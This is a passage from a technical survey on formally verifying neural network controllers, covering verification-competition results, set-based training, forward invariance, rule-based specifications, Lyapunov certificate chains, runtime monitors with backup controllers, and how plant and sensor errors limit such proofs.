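| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 227.2, smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

The airplane and the quadrotor have the most state variables. The airplane's controller is unsafe, as a single simulated run shows. The quadrotor's controller is safe, but the time needed to prove this varies greatly. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting set was a hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain variables, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

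No program solved the docking problem, or the cart-pole problem with its full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failure to the specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove that the spacecraft obeys this limit when the range of starting velocities was halved. For the cart-pole, they suspect that the frequent control steps are the cause, which is consistent with the rotating example.

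VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend and switches between its nine networks according to the last advisory. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. For the next ten seconds, the altitude difference must stay above 100 feet whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. Up to three choices at each step allow as many as 59,049 sequences. Rather than check them all, the programs fixed how the pilot chooses. If the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, the system is safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and unsafe for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, the system is safe only for 19.5.

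No network could have passed the two fastest cases. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest permitted climb. A proof can therefore fail because the specification is impossible to meet rather than because the controller is bad.

Immrax analyzes a slightly different system, in which the network updates its command continuously. The single pendulum violates its specification in that system, although the other three programs proved that it meets the specification when the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds. For attitude control, the results table lists a violation for immrax, but the accompanying text describes a proof.

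The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons.

### Training over longer and longer horizons

The navigation results show that training on sets can make a controller much easier to verify. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could prove safety only for the set-trained controller.

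In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers to stay safe for a target number of steps, $K$. They start with a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which rewards good performance and penalises violations in simulation. They then divide the starting region into cells, splitting most finely along the variables that affect the safety bounds most.

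Training proceeds in phases. In phase $k$, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the state after $k$ steps from every cell. If the bounds from a cell overlap an unsafe region, that cell joins the training set. Suppose the unsafe region is the interval from $a$ to $b$ and the state lies between $l$ and $h$. The penalty is

$$C = \max(h - a, 0) \cdot \max(b - l, 0)$$

which is zero when the state's range lies entirely on one side of the unsafe interval. A phase ends when every cell passes or training reaches a limit on the number of attempts, and the next phase adds a step.

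Fixing step 30 can break step 12, so Wu and colleagues also keep a buffer $B$ of difficult cells. Whenever the bounds from a cell come close to an unsafe region, they store the cell together with the step at which this happened. With $\bar R_k(S)$ for the bounds after $k$ steps from a set $S$, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\Big(C\big(\bar R_k(S_{\text{fail}})\big) + \sum_{(S_i,\,i) \in B} C\big(\bar R_i(S_i)\big)\Big)$$

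where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $S_{\text{fail}}$ contains the cells that fail in the current phase.

Bounding 50 steps at once requires analysing 50 copies of the controller and the plant, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Wu and colleagues therefore split the horizon into blocks of several steps and start each block from the box that bounds the states at the end of the previous one. For one cell of a three-dimensional drone problem with eight steps, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 404 seconds to 50. Each new box reintroduces some of the wrapping effect, but training on the bounds favours controllers that keep it small.

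A single controller often still fails when it starts from a few cells. Wu and colleagues group these cells by the kind of violation, such as hitting a particular obstacle, and train a copy of the controller for each group. They repeat this until every cell has a controller with a proof. When the machine starts, it looks up its cell and uses the matching controller from then on.

The table shows the results. The fourth column gives the longest horizon that any of six other training methods achieved over the whole starting region.

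| System | State variables | Steps proved | Best other method | Share proved with one controller | Controllers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 100% | 1 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 99.0% | 2 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 97.6% | 4 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 96.9% | 2 |
| Three-dimensional drone | 12 | 15 | 4 | 74.7% | several |

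With the extra controllers, the proved share rose to 100% in every case. On the planar drone with fixed obstacles, one of the other controllers was safe in 99.5% of simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove 50 safe steps from even one cell.

The effect on performance varied by task. In lane following, the verified controller received 44% less reward than the best alternative, but in driving among moving obstacles, the verified controller received the most reward of any method.

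The proofs cover only short periods. A drone step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. Even 0.3 seconds is not trivial, because with its motors off, the three-dimensional drone would hit the obstacle that represents the ground within about 0.23 seconds from almost any starting state. The moving obstacles are less demanding than they sound, since in the planar drone problem none moves more than a third of its width during the one second the proof covers.

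Small neural networks replace the plants' original equations, as in the 2021 work of Dai and colleagues, so the proofs do not cover those equations. The networks here have two layers of 6 to 16 neurons each.

### Work since 2024

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) drops the reward and trains on reachable sets alone. The loss pulls the centre of each set towards the goal and penalises the sets' volume and any overlap with obstacles. For a unicycle with three state variables, a network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons reached the goal in 24 steps, and all the computed sets avoided the obstacles. A linear controller also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its computed sets overlapped an obstacle, so the proof failed.

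The volume penalty affects how easy a controller is to verify. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers that behaved almost identically, one with a penalty weight of 4 and the other with 0.05. The bounds were much tighter for the controller trained with the larger weight. They also trained a controller that brought a six-variable quadrotor model to its goal in 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. The model consists of three carts like those described earlier, with drag and weak coupling, and leaves out the tilting that makes real drones nonlinear.

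Rober points out that training can also use sets that are only approximately right, because a separate check has to follow anyway. An early version of this idea estimates the sets from simulated runs, which took 0.33 seconds on one example, compared with 31.8 seconds for a sound calculation. An approximate set can miss real violations, so training on it may produce a controller that fails the final check.

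Shen and Chou's program, DiffReach, speeds up the sound calculation itself. It runs on a graphics processor and supplies gradients for training. On a network that models a plant, it was about 100 times faster than a standard CROWN implementation. Shen and Chou add the total width of the reachable sets to the training loss and gradually lengthen the horizon, as Wu and colleagues do. On quadrotor and object-pushing tasks, this made the sets much tighter with only a slight loss of accuracy.

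DiffReach also computed sets for six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables over 100 steps, or two seconds. This took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for one quadrotor, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling. The starting uncertainty was only 0.05 in position and velocity, and the test measured how tight the sets were, not whether a trained controller was safe. For a ten-joint arm with 40 variables, the computed range in one direction was about twice as wide as the sampled one, and still 1.4 times as wide after 512 splits.

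Long horizons remain a problem even after training on sets. When Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor tests to up to five times the original length, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42% of the continuous-time runs. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%.

### After the last proved step

A proof that covers a limited time can be correct even if a crash is unavoidable just after that time ends. In the last state it covers, the system may be like the car described earlier, in a safe position but already going too fast to stop.

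A proof over a finite horizon is enough for a task that ends within that horizon, but few tasks are that short. An hour's flight at 0.02 seconds per step takes 180,000 steps, and Wu and colleagues proved their drones safe for at most 50. They also tested ten million starting states over 500 steps and found no failures. This is good evidence that the controllers stay safe for longer, but it isn't proof, because the tests cover only a sample of starting states. They name the finite-horizon guarantee, which is weaker than forward invariance, as a key limitation of their method, and argue that forward invariance has been too hard to achieve for all but the simplest systems.

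A proof of safety over $K$ steps covers unlimited time if every state is back inside the starting set after $K$ steps and all the sets along the way are safe, because the same proof then applies to each following block of $K$ steps. In the rotating example, the exact sets extend to 1.043, 1.038 and 0.996 after one, two and three steps. The third set fits inside the original square, so the three-step proof covers unlimited time, provided that states out to 1.043 are safe. An analysis that encloses the set in a new box at every step cannot prove this, because its boxes keep growing.

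Chaudhury and colleagues train for invariance directly by adding a loss term that penalises movement of the computed set's boundaries from one step to the next after step 22. For the unicycle, the set at step 23 then lay inside the set at step 22, which makes the step-22 set forward invariant. The finite proof covers the steps up to that point, and invariance extends it to all later steps. But the invariant set is about 5.5 units long and the goal region only 1, so the proof guarantees that the vehicle stays near the goal, not that it stays inside the goal region.

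An invariant set can also be easier to verify than a long run of the system. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) compared the two approaches on networks with two hidden layers of up to 1,024 neurons each. Over 50 steps, accumulated error prevented the reachability tools NNV and JuliaReach from proving some of the controllers safe. The invariant method proved all of them safe in a few seconds, because it only has to check one step from each state in the set. However, someone must first find a suitable set. The region of attraction of a Lyapunov function would work, and a proof over a finite number of steps could then show that the system reaches this region from a larger set of starting states.

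When no invariant set is available, k-induction may still work. It requires proving that the system's first $k$ states are safe and that any $k$ safe states in a row lead to another safe state. Together, these imply safety for unlimited time.

Take a machine with a delay, where $x$ is the current deviation and $y$ is the deviation to which an earlier command has already committed it:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t / 2$$

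States with $|x| \le 1$ are safe. The second part of the proof needs two consecutive safe states, because a single safe state, such as $x = 0.5$ and $y = 3$, can be followed by an unsafe one. Two are enough because the deviation always halves over two steps, so if $|x_t| \le 1$, then $|x_{t+2}| \le 0.5$. If $|x|$ and $|y|$ are both at most 1 at the start, the first two states are safe, and so are all later ones.

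Wu and colleagues proved only the first part for their drones. The second part has to hold for every run of $k$ safe states, including runs the drone could never reach from its starting region. If a drone could fly safely for 200 steps from one of these unreachable states and then crash, $k$ would have to be more than 200. The verifier would also have to analyse $k$ copies of the network and the plant together, over the whole safe region instead of a small starting set.

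## Designs that reduce what has to be proved

Some designs avoid much of the work of analyzing how a closed-loop system behaves over time. They base part of the safety argument on an older control-theory proof, a chain of smaller certificates, the structure of the network, or a monitor that runs while the machine operates.

### Reusing a control-theory proof

A car won't hit the car ahead if it always leaves enough room to stop. The proof of this rule holds for any controller that obeys it, however the controller picks its commands. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns rules of this kind into specifications for neural networks. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proven rule and derives which commands are safe in each state. The verifier then only has to check that the network always picks one of them.

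Their cruise-control example shows the calculation. Let $p$ be the gap to the lead car, which drives at constant speed, and $s$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The following car can brake by at most $B$ and chooses a new braking level $a$ at least every $T$ seconds. At full braking it closes a further $s^2/2B$ before the gap stops shrinking, so it has to stay in the set of states where

$$p > 0, \qquad p \ge \frac{s^2}{2B}$$

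Braking by $a$ for $T$ seconds changes the closing speed to $s - aT$ and the gap to $p - sT + aT^2/2$. The car still has room to stop afterwards if

$$p - sT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 \;>\; \frac{(s - aT)^2}{2B}$$

A second condition covers periods in which the gap stops shrinking partway through, because the gap reaches its minimum before the period ends. The rule always allows full braking, because under full braking the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the gap.

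Teuber and colleagues use $T = 0.1$ and $B = 100$ in the model's units. At a closing speed of 20, the stopping distance is 2. With a gap of 5, the network may coast, which leaves a gap of 3. With a gap of 3.5, coasting would leave 1.5, which is less than the stopping distance, so the network has to brake by more than about 21. It can choose any level above that, up to 100, for instance to keep the ride comfortable.

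From any state with room to stop, every allowed command leads to another such state. These states therefore form a forward-invariant set, and the guarantee has no time limit. The verifier also only has to check a single pass through a network with two inputs, without modeling the plant.

That question contains squared terms, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second procedure, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns result only from this approximation, so Mosaic checks each one against the true curves with an exact solver, which keeps the method complete. The solver handles only as many variables as the network has inputs, because a ReLU network is a single linear function around any one input.

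Mosaic found that a cruise controller with four layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, chose an unsafe command in about 3% of states. Some of these choices led to crashes in simulation. The controller was then retrained, with about 13% of the practice runs starting in the unsafe regions Mosaic had listed. After two rounds, the proof succeeded everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, and took 124 seconds.

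Reachability programs did much worse on this task. When run on only 0.009% of the states, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR proved nothing, and NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the car would stay safe for 0.1 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also used NNV to check whether the car could leave the set of states in which it has room to stop. NNV requires a set with straight edges, so they trimmed this one slightly, and with one choice of settings NNV passed the network that crashes. The trimming had removed the states near the boundary, where unsafe commands are most likely.

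The largest test used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 45 neurons, larger than the VerticalCAS networks in the competition. Each network handles one previous advisory to the pilot. For an intruder in level flight, the proofs covered relative heights up to 8,000 feet in either direction, whereas the competition problem covers a 4-foot range of starting heights. Two of the eight networks were proved safe under these conditions, in about 20 minutes each, but the proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and both networks gave unsafe advice when the intruder was climbing or descending. The other six were unsafe even for level flight, and listing all their unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network. In one case, a network reversed its earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

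The main objection is that someone has to prove the rule first, and for many machines nobody has. Teuber and colleagues reply that control theory already has such proofs for a range of systems, that software can derive some rules automatically, and that one proof covers every later version of the network. Their reply is persuasive for cars in a lane and aircraft on collision courses, but it doesn't help with a machine whose safe states nobody can describe. Chung and Kousik faced the same obstacle when they needed a control-invariant set.

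Using an existing rule also means accepting its assumptions. In the cruise-control proof, the lead car never changes speed, but in the competition's version it brakes suddenly. The guarantee with no time limit doesn't cover the situation that the five-second guarantee was designed for. A rule for a braking lead car would need a larger gap, and the network would have to pass a new check against that rule.

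### A chain of certificates

When no proved rule exists, training has to find a certificate, which gets harder as the starting region grows. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) divides the job among several controllers. Each has its own certificate and only has to bring the system to a region where the next controller can take over.

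The experiments used the spacecraft-docking task that no program solved in the 2026 competition, but with a smaller network. A 12-kilogram craft with four state variables has to reach another craft while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. Reaching the target was much easier to learn than obeying the limit. One controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all of 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them.

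Each certificate $V$ has to meet three conditions:

- $V \le 1$ at every starting state.
- From any state outside the goal with $V \le 1$, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $10^{-7}$.
- $V \ge 1.00001$ at every unsafe state.

Together these ensure that the craft reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. The deadline they guarantee is too long to be useful, because $V$ could take ten million steps to fall by 1. Simulated controllers of similar size usually docked in 50 to 60 steps.

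Mandal and colleagues first made the certificate easier to learn by fixing its value at −10 in the goal region and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so that the third condition holds automatically. The controllers had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificates two layers of 30. With fixed values, all five training runs succeeded for starting positions within 2 metres of the target along each axis. Two of five succeeded at 3 metres and none at 4, with a limit of 12 hours per run. Without fixed values, only one run succeeded, at 1 metre.

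The chain then extended the range of starting positions. The first controller handles those out to 3 metres. The second handles those out to 5 metres, and its goal is to reach any state where the first certificate is at most 1. Three more stages extend the range to 7, 9 and 11 metres. All five runs of every added stage succeeded, and Mandal and colleagues put the total time at a little over nine hours, counting only the fastest run at each stage. In flight, the craft uses the controller for its current stage and switches when it reaches that stage's goal.

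*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, by Mandal, Amir and colleagues, describes several other approaches that failed on the same spacecraft. Computing reachable sets forwards never produced a set that fitted inside the goal. Computing them backwards from the goal gave sets too small to be useful. Another approach divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever the craft could pass between them in that direction. The arrows formed loops and paths out of the region that no real trajectory follows, and dividing the cells further didn't remove them.

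A version of k-induction proved that, for starting positions out to 25 metres along each axis, either the craft's distance from the target or its speed falls within 12 steps. This means the craft eventually moves towards the target, but not that it arrives. Even this weaker property did not hold for the original controller, which had two layers of 256 neurons. From one starting point about 0.7 metres from the target, the craft flew steadily away before turning back. Mandal and colleagues changed the reward to encourage direct approaches, and the resulting controller behaved simply enough to verify.

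Splitting the certificate doesn't reduce the number of state variables, and someone still has to choose the stages. The proofs also assume that the craft starts at rest. In the original task, it starts up to 150 metres away, and covering that distance at two metres per stage would take about 75 stages. But each proof involves only the current controller, its certificate and the previous certificate, so adding stages doesn't add networks to any single proof.

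### Building part of the property into the network

Fixing the certificate's value on the unsafe states is a simple case of a property that holds by construction. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, applied the idea to the controller's weights. A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so on each piece its command is $u = Kx + b$ for some $K$ and $b$. Their method decides in advance which values of $K$ and $b$ are safe:

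1. Divide the state space into cells, and divide the possible values of $K$ and $b$ into cells as well.
2. For each pair, enclose all the states that the plant could reach in one step.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark every state cell from which each choice of controller cell might lead to an unsafe cell, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. For each remaining state cell, keep the controller cells that are certain to lead to another remaining cell.

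Training then produces a small network for each state cell. A projection step adjusts the network's last layer so that every linear piece in the cell has safe values. A linear program can find a small adjustment because the hidden layers determine where the pieces lie, and the slopes depend linearly on the last layer's weights.

The two-neuron network used earlier shows what this does:

$$f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

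Its slope is 1 to the left of zero and $1 - w$ to the right. Suppose that only slopes between 0.4 and 1 are safe and that training ends with $w = 0.8$, which gives a slope of 0.2 on the right. The projection lowers $w$ to 0.6. The output rises by 0.2 at $x = 1$, by less between 0 and 1, and stays the same for negative inputs.

The result is safe however badly training went, but whether it reaches the goal needs a separate check. In a simulation of a wheeled robot with three state variables, Sun and Shoukry trained a network of four hidden neurons for each of about 400 cells in one workspace, which took under eight minutes. The robot avoided every obstacle and reached its goal in the runs they show. Ordinary imitation learning on the same data, with networks of up to three layers of 128 neurons, still hit obstacles from some starting points. Sun and Shoukry also ran the method on a small robot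 car, allowing for model error in the reachable sets, and the car drove several laps of a track without a collision.

This approach excludes some good controllers, because it rejects a whole cell of controllers if any one of them might be unsafe from any state in the cell. Sun and Shoukry say the projection usually changes little if the training data already respects the safe values. In their robot simulations, they applied it only once, at the end.

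The grid is a more serious limit. In a test on simple linear systems, the number of state cells rose from 69 for two variables to 17,664 for ten, and building the table of transitions took about 2.8 hours. Each added variable only doubled the count, which means the test split that variable's range into two intervals. Using ten intervals for each of the eight added variables would have given 6.9 billion cells. The controller cells multiply too. A drone with twelve state variables and four commands has 52 numbers in $K$ and $b$, and cutting each number's range in half gives $2^{52}$ cells, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

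Other designs restrict the network so that the remaining proof needs fewer boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* builds both the controller and $V$ from layers that limit how steep they can be:

$$\|\pi(x) - \pi(x')\| \le \gamma\,\|x - x'\|$$

For smooth networks, these layers also give a limit $H$ on the curvature. If $\Phi$ is a quantity that must never be negative, such as the rate at which $V$ falls, then on a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $v$,

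$$\Phi(x) \;\ge\; \Phi(c) - |\nabla \Phi(c)| \cdot v - \tfrac{1}{2} H \|v\|^2$$

In a one-variable example, suppose $\Phi(c) = 1$, the slope is 1 at the centre and at most 10 elsewhere, and $H = 10$. For a box of half-width 0.2, using only the maximum slope gives a lower bound of −1, but the formula gives 0.6, which is positive and therefore proves the condition throughout the box. In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

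The paper acknowledges that such networks can represent fewer functions, but argues that multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small constant makes it flatter without making it invalid, and that a controller can have a larger limit if it needs one. Flattening the function saves no work by itself, because the required fall in $V$ shrinks by the same factor. The controller's limit matters a great deal. For example, the plant $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$ doubles its deviation at every step unless the controller corrects it. If the controller outputs zero at the target and $\gamma \le 1$, its command can cancel at most half of the doubled deviation, so the deviation never shrinks and training cannot stabilise the plant without a higher limit.

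*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* guarantees instead that $V$ is positive away from the target. One of its designs is

$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2, \qquad \mu\|x - x'\| \le \|G(x) - G(x')\| \le \nu\|x - x'\|$$

where $G$ is a network whose layers enforce both limits. $V$ then lies between $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2\|x\|^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu^2\|x\|^2$, and only the fall in $V$ needs a proof.

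These limits also restrict the shape of the region the proof can cover. The region where $V < \rho$ contains a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\rho}/\nu$ and fits inside one of radius $\sqrt{2\rho}/\mu$, so with $\nu = 2\mu$ it can reach at most twice as far in one direction as in another. If the states the controller can stabilise form an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, the proved region can cover at most about a quarter of it. Rescaling the state variables or raising $\nu/\mu$ helps if the designer knows roughly what shape to expect. Another design in the paper makes $V$ convex, so the region can't bend around an obstacle.

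The saving in verification is smaller than it may seem, because CT-BaB already gets positivity from its formula for $V$ and uses the millions of boxes in its proofs to check that $V$ falls. The squared output in the new design can slow that check, because the solver has to handle a quadratic objective instead of a linear one.

### A monitor and a backup

All the designs so far need a proof about the network, or a network simple enough to project. A runtime monitor removes that requirement. At every step it looks at the network's proposed command and replaces it with a backup command if it isn't safe:

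$$u_t = \begin{cases} \pi(x_t) & \text{if } \pi(x_t) \in A(x_t) \\ b(x_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of allowed commands and $b$ is the backup controller. The proof must show that, for every state $x$ in a safe set $S$, the backup command is in $A(x)$ and every command in $A(x)$ leads to a state in $S$. The proof doesn't involve the network $\pi$, so the network can have any number of parameters and any kind of layer. It can also read camera images, provided the monitor gets the state from another source.

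The cruise-control rule already provides both a monitor and a backup. ModelPlex, the method VerSAILLE uses to turn the rule into a specification, also produces monitors that check commands as a controller runs. For the car, the monitor evaluates the inequalities given earlier, and the backup is full braking.

A certified Lyapunov function can play the same role. If a small controller has a proved region of attraction, the monitor can predict the next state and switch to the small controller whenever the large network would take the system out of that region. This guarantees that the system stays in the region but not that it converges, because the convergence proof applies only while the small controller is running. The monitor also confines the system to the region, which may be small, as it was for CT-BaB's drones.

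The monitor needs accurate information about the current state and the plant's worst-case behavior, and errors in either can be dangerous. Suppose the car can brake at only 80 rather than the assumed 100. At a gap of 4.1 and a closing speed of 20, the monitor lets the network coast because the next gap will be 2.1 and the calculated stopping distance is 2. The true stopping distance is 2.5, so the car hits the one ahead at a relative speed of 8. Assuming weaker brakes prevents this but makes the monitor step in earlier. With an assumed braking limit of 50, it would allow coasting at this speed only if the gap was above 6, instead of 4.

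Interventions can also make the machine behave worse than either controller would alone. Suppose a network always commands coasting, and the car starts with a gap of 3.5 and a closing speed of 20. The monitor brakes fully for one period, lets the car coast for the next because coasting is safe again, and then brakes fully again. Steady braking at 60 would also have been safe, and much smoother.

The performance lost this way depends on how often the network outputs an unsafe command. The first version of the large cruise controller did so in about 3% of states, although the share of driving time could be quite different. Training can make unsafe commands less frequent, either by adding practice in the states where the monitor would intervene or by keeping the monitor active during training. Restricting commands may also reduce performance less than repairing weights does, as it did in Chung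 and Kousik's cart experiment.

Sun and Shoukry object that such methods are often slow to compute or work only for certain controllers. The car's check takes a few multiplications, but the monitor for a plant without a simple rule might have to solve an optimisation problem within each control period, and missing that deadline is as bad as getting the answer wrong.

### What each design needs

| Design | Needed in advance | Needed while running | Networks in the tests | What is proved |
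|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused proof, Teuber and colleagues | plant equations and a proved rule for safe commands | nothing extra | up to 270 neurons | safety for unlimited time |
| Certificate chain, Mandal and colleagues | plant equations and a list of stages | a switch between stages | five controllers of 40 neurons, five certificates of 60 | safety and arrival at the goal |
| Weight projection, Sun and Shoukry | plant model and grids of states and controllers | a switch between cells | 4 neurons per cell | safety for unlimited time |
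| Monitor and backup | worst-case plant behaviour and a proved backup | accurate state, a check at every step | no limit on size | safety for unlimited time |

Limits on steepness and built-in positivity are missing from the table because they only make another proof easier.

The monitor is the only design that leaves the network unverified, yet it needs the same knowledge of the plant as VerSAILLE does. An engineer who has a proved rule can therefore choose between checking the network once before use and checking each command while the system runs. Checking the network beforehand avoids interventions and shows where to retrain, but so far it has worked only for networks of a few hundred neurons. Checking each command works with any network but depends on accurate measurements for as long as the machine runs.

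A backup controller can also take over only where the network has not been proved safe. The retrained cruise controller lacked a proof only at gaps below 0.08 and relative speeds of at most 2, and Teuber and colleagues suggest switching to emergency braking there. Since the rule always allows full braking, the guarantee would then cover the whole operating region. The backup would be used in less than a hundred-thousandth of the states, measured by area.

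## From a proof about a model to a controller in service

A proof is about a mathematical model, and the real machine can differ from that model in its physics, sensors, arithmetic and software. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to trace these differences through the proof. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, a neural network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, the sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the edges of the road are 3 units from the centre.

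Let $p_t$ be the car's true position, $u_t$ the network's command and $d_t$ the change in the wind. The car then moves according to

$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + u_t + d_t$$

where the first two terms mean that the car keeps drifting at its current sideways speed. The network reads $s_t = p_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ is the sensor error. Its specification is that $r_t = u_t + 2s_t - s_{t-1}$ stays between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre. Substituting this into the car's motion gives

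$$p_{t+1} = r_t - 2e_t + e_{t-1} + d_t$$

The four terms are at most 1.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 in size. These bounds add up to 3, so the car never leaves the road.

Each number needs its own evidence. Weather records could support the limit on the wind, and calibration tests could support the limit on the sensor error. A verifier can prove the limit on $r_t$, but usually only for a network that computes in exact arithmetic.

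### Errors in the plant model

The 3 units are a fixed total, so a larger sensor error leaves less for the network. If the sensor can be off by 0.5 instead of 0.25, its share doubles to 1.5 and the network's share falls from 1.25 to 0.5. At a sensor error of two thirds, the network's share is zero. Above that, this proof can't succeed for any network, however well it is trained.

Uncertainty about the plant's equations can have the same effect. Suppose the deviation from a target follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$, and an engineer knows only that $a$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The command $u_t = -2x_t$ at least halves the deviation for any $a$ in that range. If $a$ could be anywhere between 0.8 and 3.2, the possible next states from $x_t = 1$ would cover a range 2.4 wide, which no command can fit between −1 and 1. So no single command would reduce the deviation for every possible $a$, even though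 the plant would be easy to stabilise if $a$ were known. The engineer has to measure $a$ more precisely before training can help.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train controllers for machines whose equations they estimate from an experiment. They assume that the state changes as $\dot x = A\,Z(x,u)$, where $Z$ is a known list of functions and the matrix $A$ is unknown. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. The experiment records states, commands and rates of change, from which they calculate $A$. If the recorded rates contain errors, many matrices are consistent with the data, and the Lyapunov function $V$ has to fall for all of them. Their condition is

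$$2\,\nabla V \cdot \hat f(x) \;+\; \alpha\,\|\Delta^\top \nabla V\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\|Z_0^\dagger Z\|^2 \;<\; 0$$

where $\hat f$ is the closed loop under the estimated model. The first term is negative if $V$ falls for that model. The second grows with $\Delta$, the bound on the measurement errors, and the third is large where the experiment collected little relevant data. Training adjusts the positive number $\alpha$ together with the two networks. A controller that passes easily on the estimated model can therefore fail once $\Delta$ is large enough.

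The method worked for a pendulum with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each recorded rate. More samples made the proof harder because the bound adds up the worst possible error of every sample, but the method could still certify a controller with 1,000 samples. If the errors were independent and random, averaging would shrink the bound, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability.

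Part of this certificate is weaker than a proof. The solver dReal checks all states except those in a small ball around the target, where Hu, Liu and Wang use a separate argument that needs an upper bound on the curvature of the closed loop. They estimate that bound by taking the largest value at many sampled states. For the pendulum, the true curvature would have to be more than four times the estimate for the argument to fail. The guarantee also depends on the list $Z$ being complete, so it doesn't apply if the real pendulum has a kind of friction that the list leaves out.

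Daggitt and colleagues handle uncertain parameters differently in a second example, a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network must choose each dose so that the current blood concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within a safe limit. The closed-loop proof uses symbols for the rates at which a patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, so it holds for any two different positive rates. A network verifier then checks the dosing network for a particular patient's rates. The model treats the body as a single compartment of blood, and the guarantee covers only patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh up to 100 kilograms.

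Someone still has to justify the bounds these methods use. A record of past winds can't rule out a stronger gust, so an engineer usually has to pick a limit, restrict operation to conditions within it and accept some risk that conditions will exceed it. When a small network replaces the plant's equations, as in the drone proofs of Dai and colleagues and of Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, the difference between the network and the equations also needs a bound.

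### Sensors and cameras

It is easy to specify an error of up to 0.25 in a measured position, but much harder to specify the camera images a controller must handle. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels allows about $10^{24{,}000}$ different images, almost all of them noise. A controller doesn't have to behave well on noise, and a proof that covered it would almost certainly fail. The specification should cover only the images that the camera could produce as an aircraft approaches a runway, but nobody has a formula for that set. It includes images showing rain, low sun, worn paint, or a vehicle parked where the training photographs show none.

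Local robustness avoids the question by covering only small changes to the pixels of existing photographs. But moving the camera slightly can change thousands of pixels by a lot, so the new view may be far outside every certified region. The indoor camera problems in the verification competition specify camera movements directly, but each proof covers only a tiny movement in one scene.

A generator network can stand in for the camera. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that vary the appearance of the scene, and produces an image. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only a few inputs, which standard closed-loop tools can analyse. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway, and proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway for every image the generator can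 produce. Someone still has to compare the generated images with real ones to show that they are similar enough.

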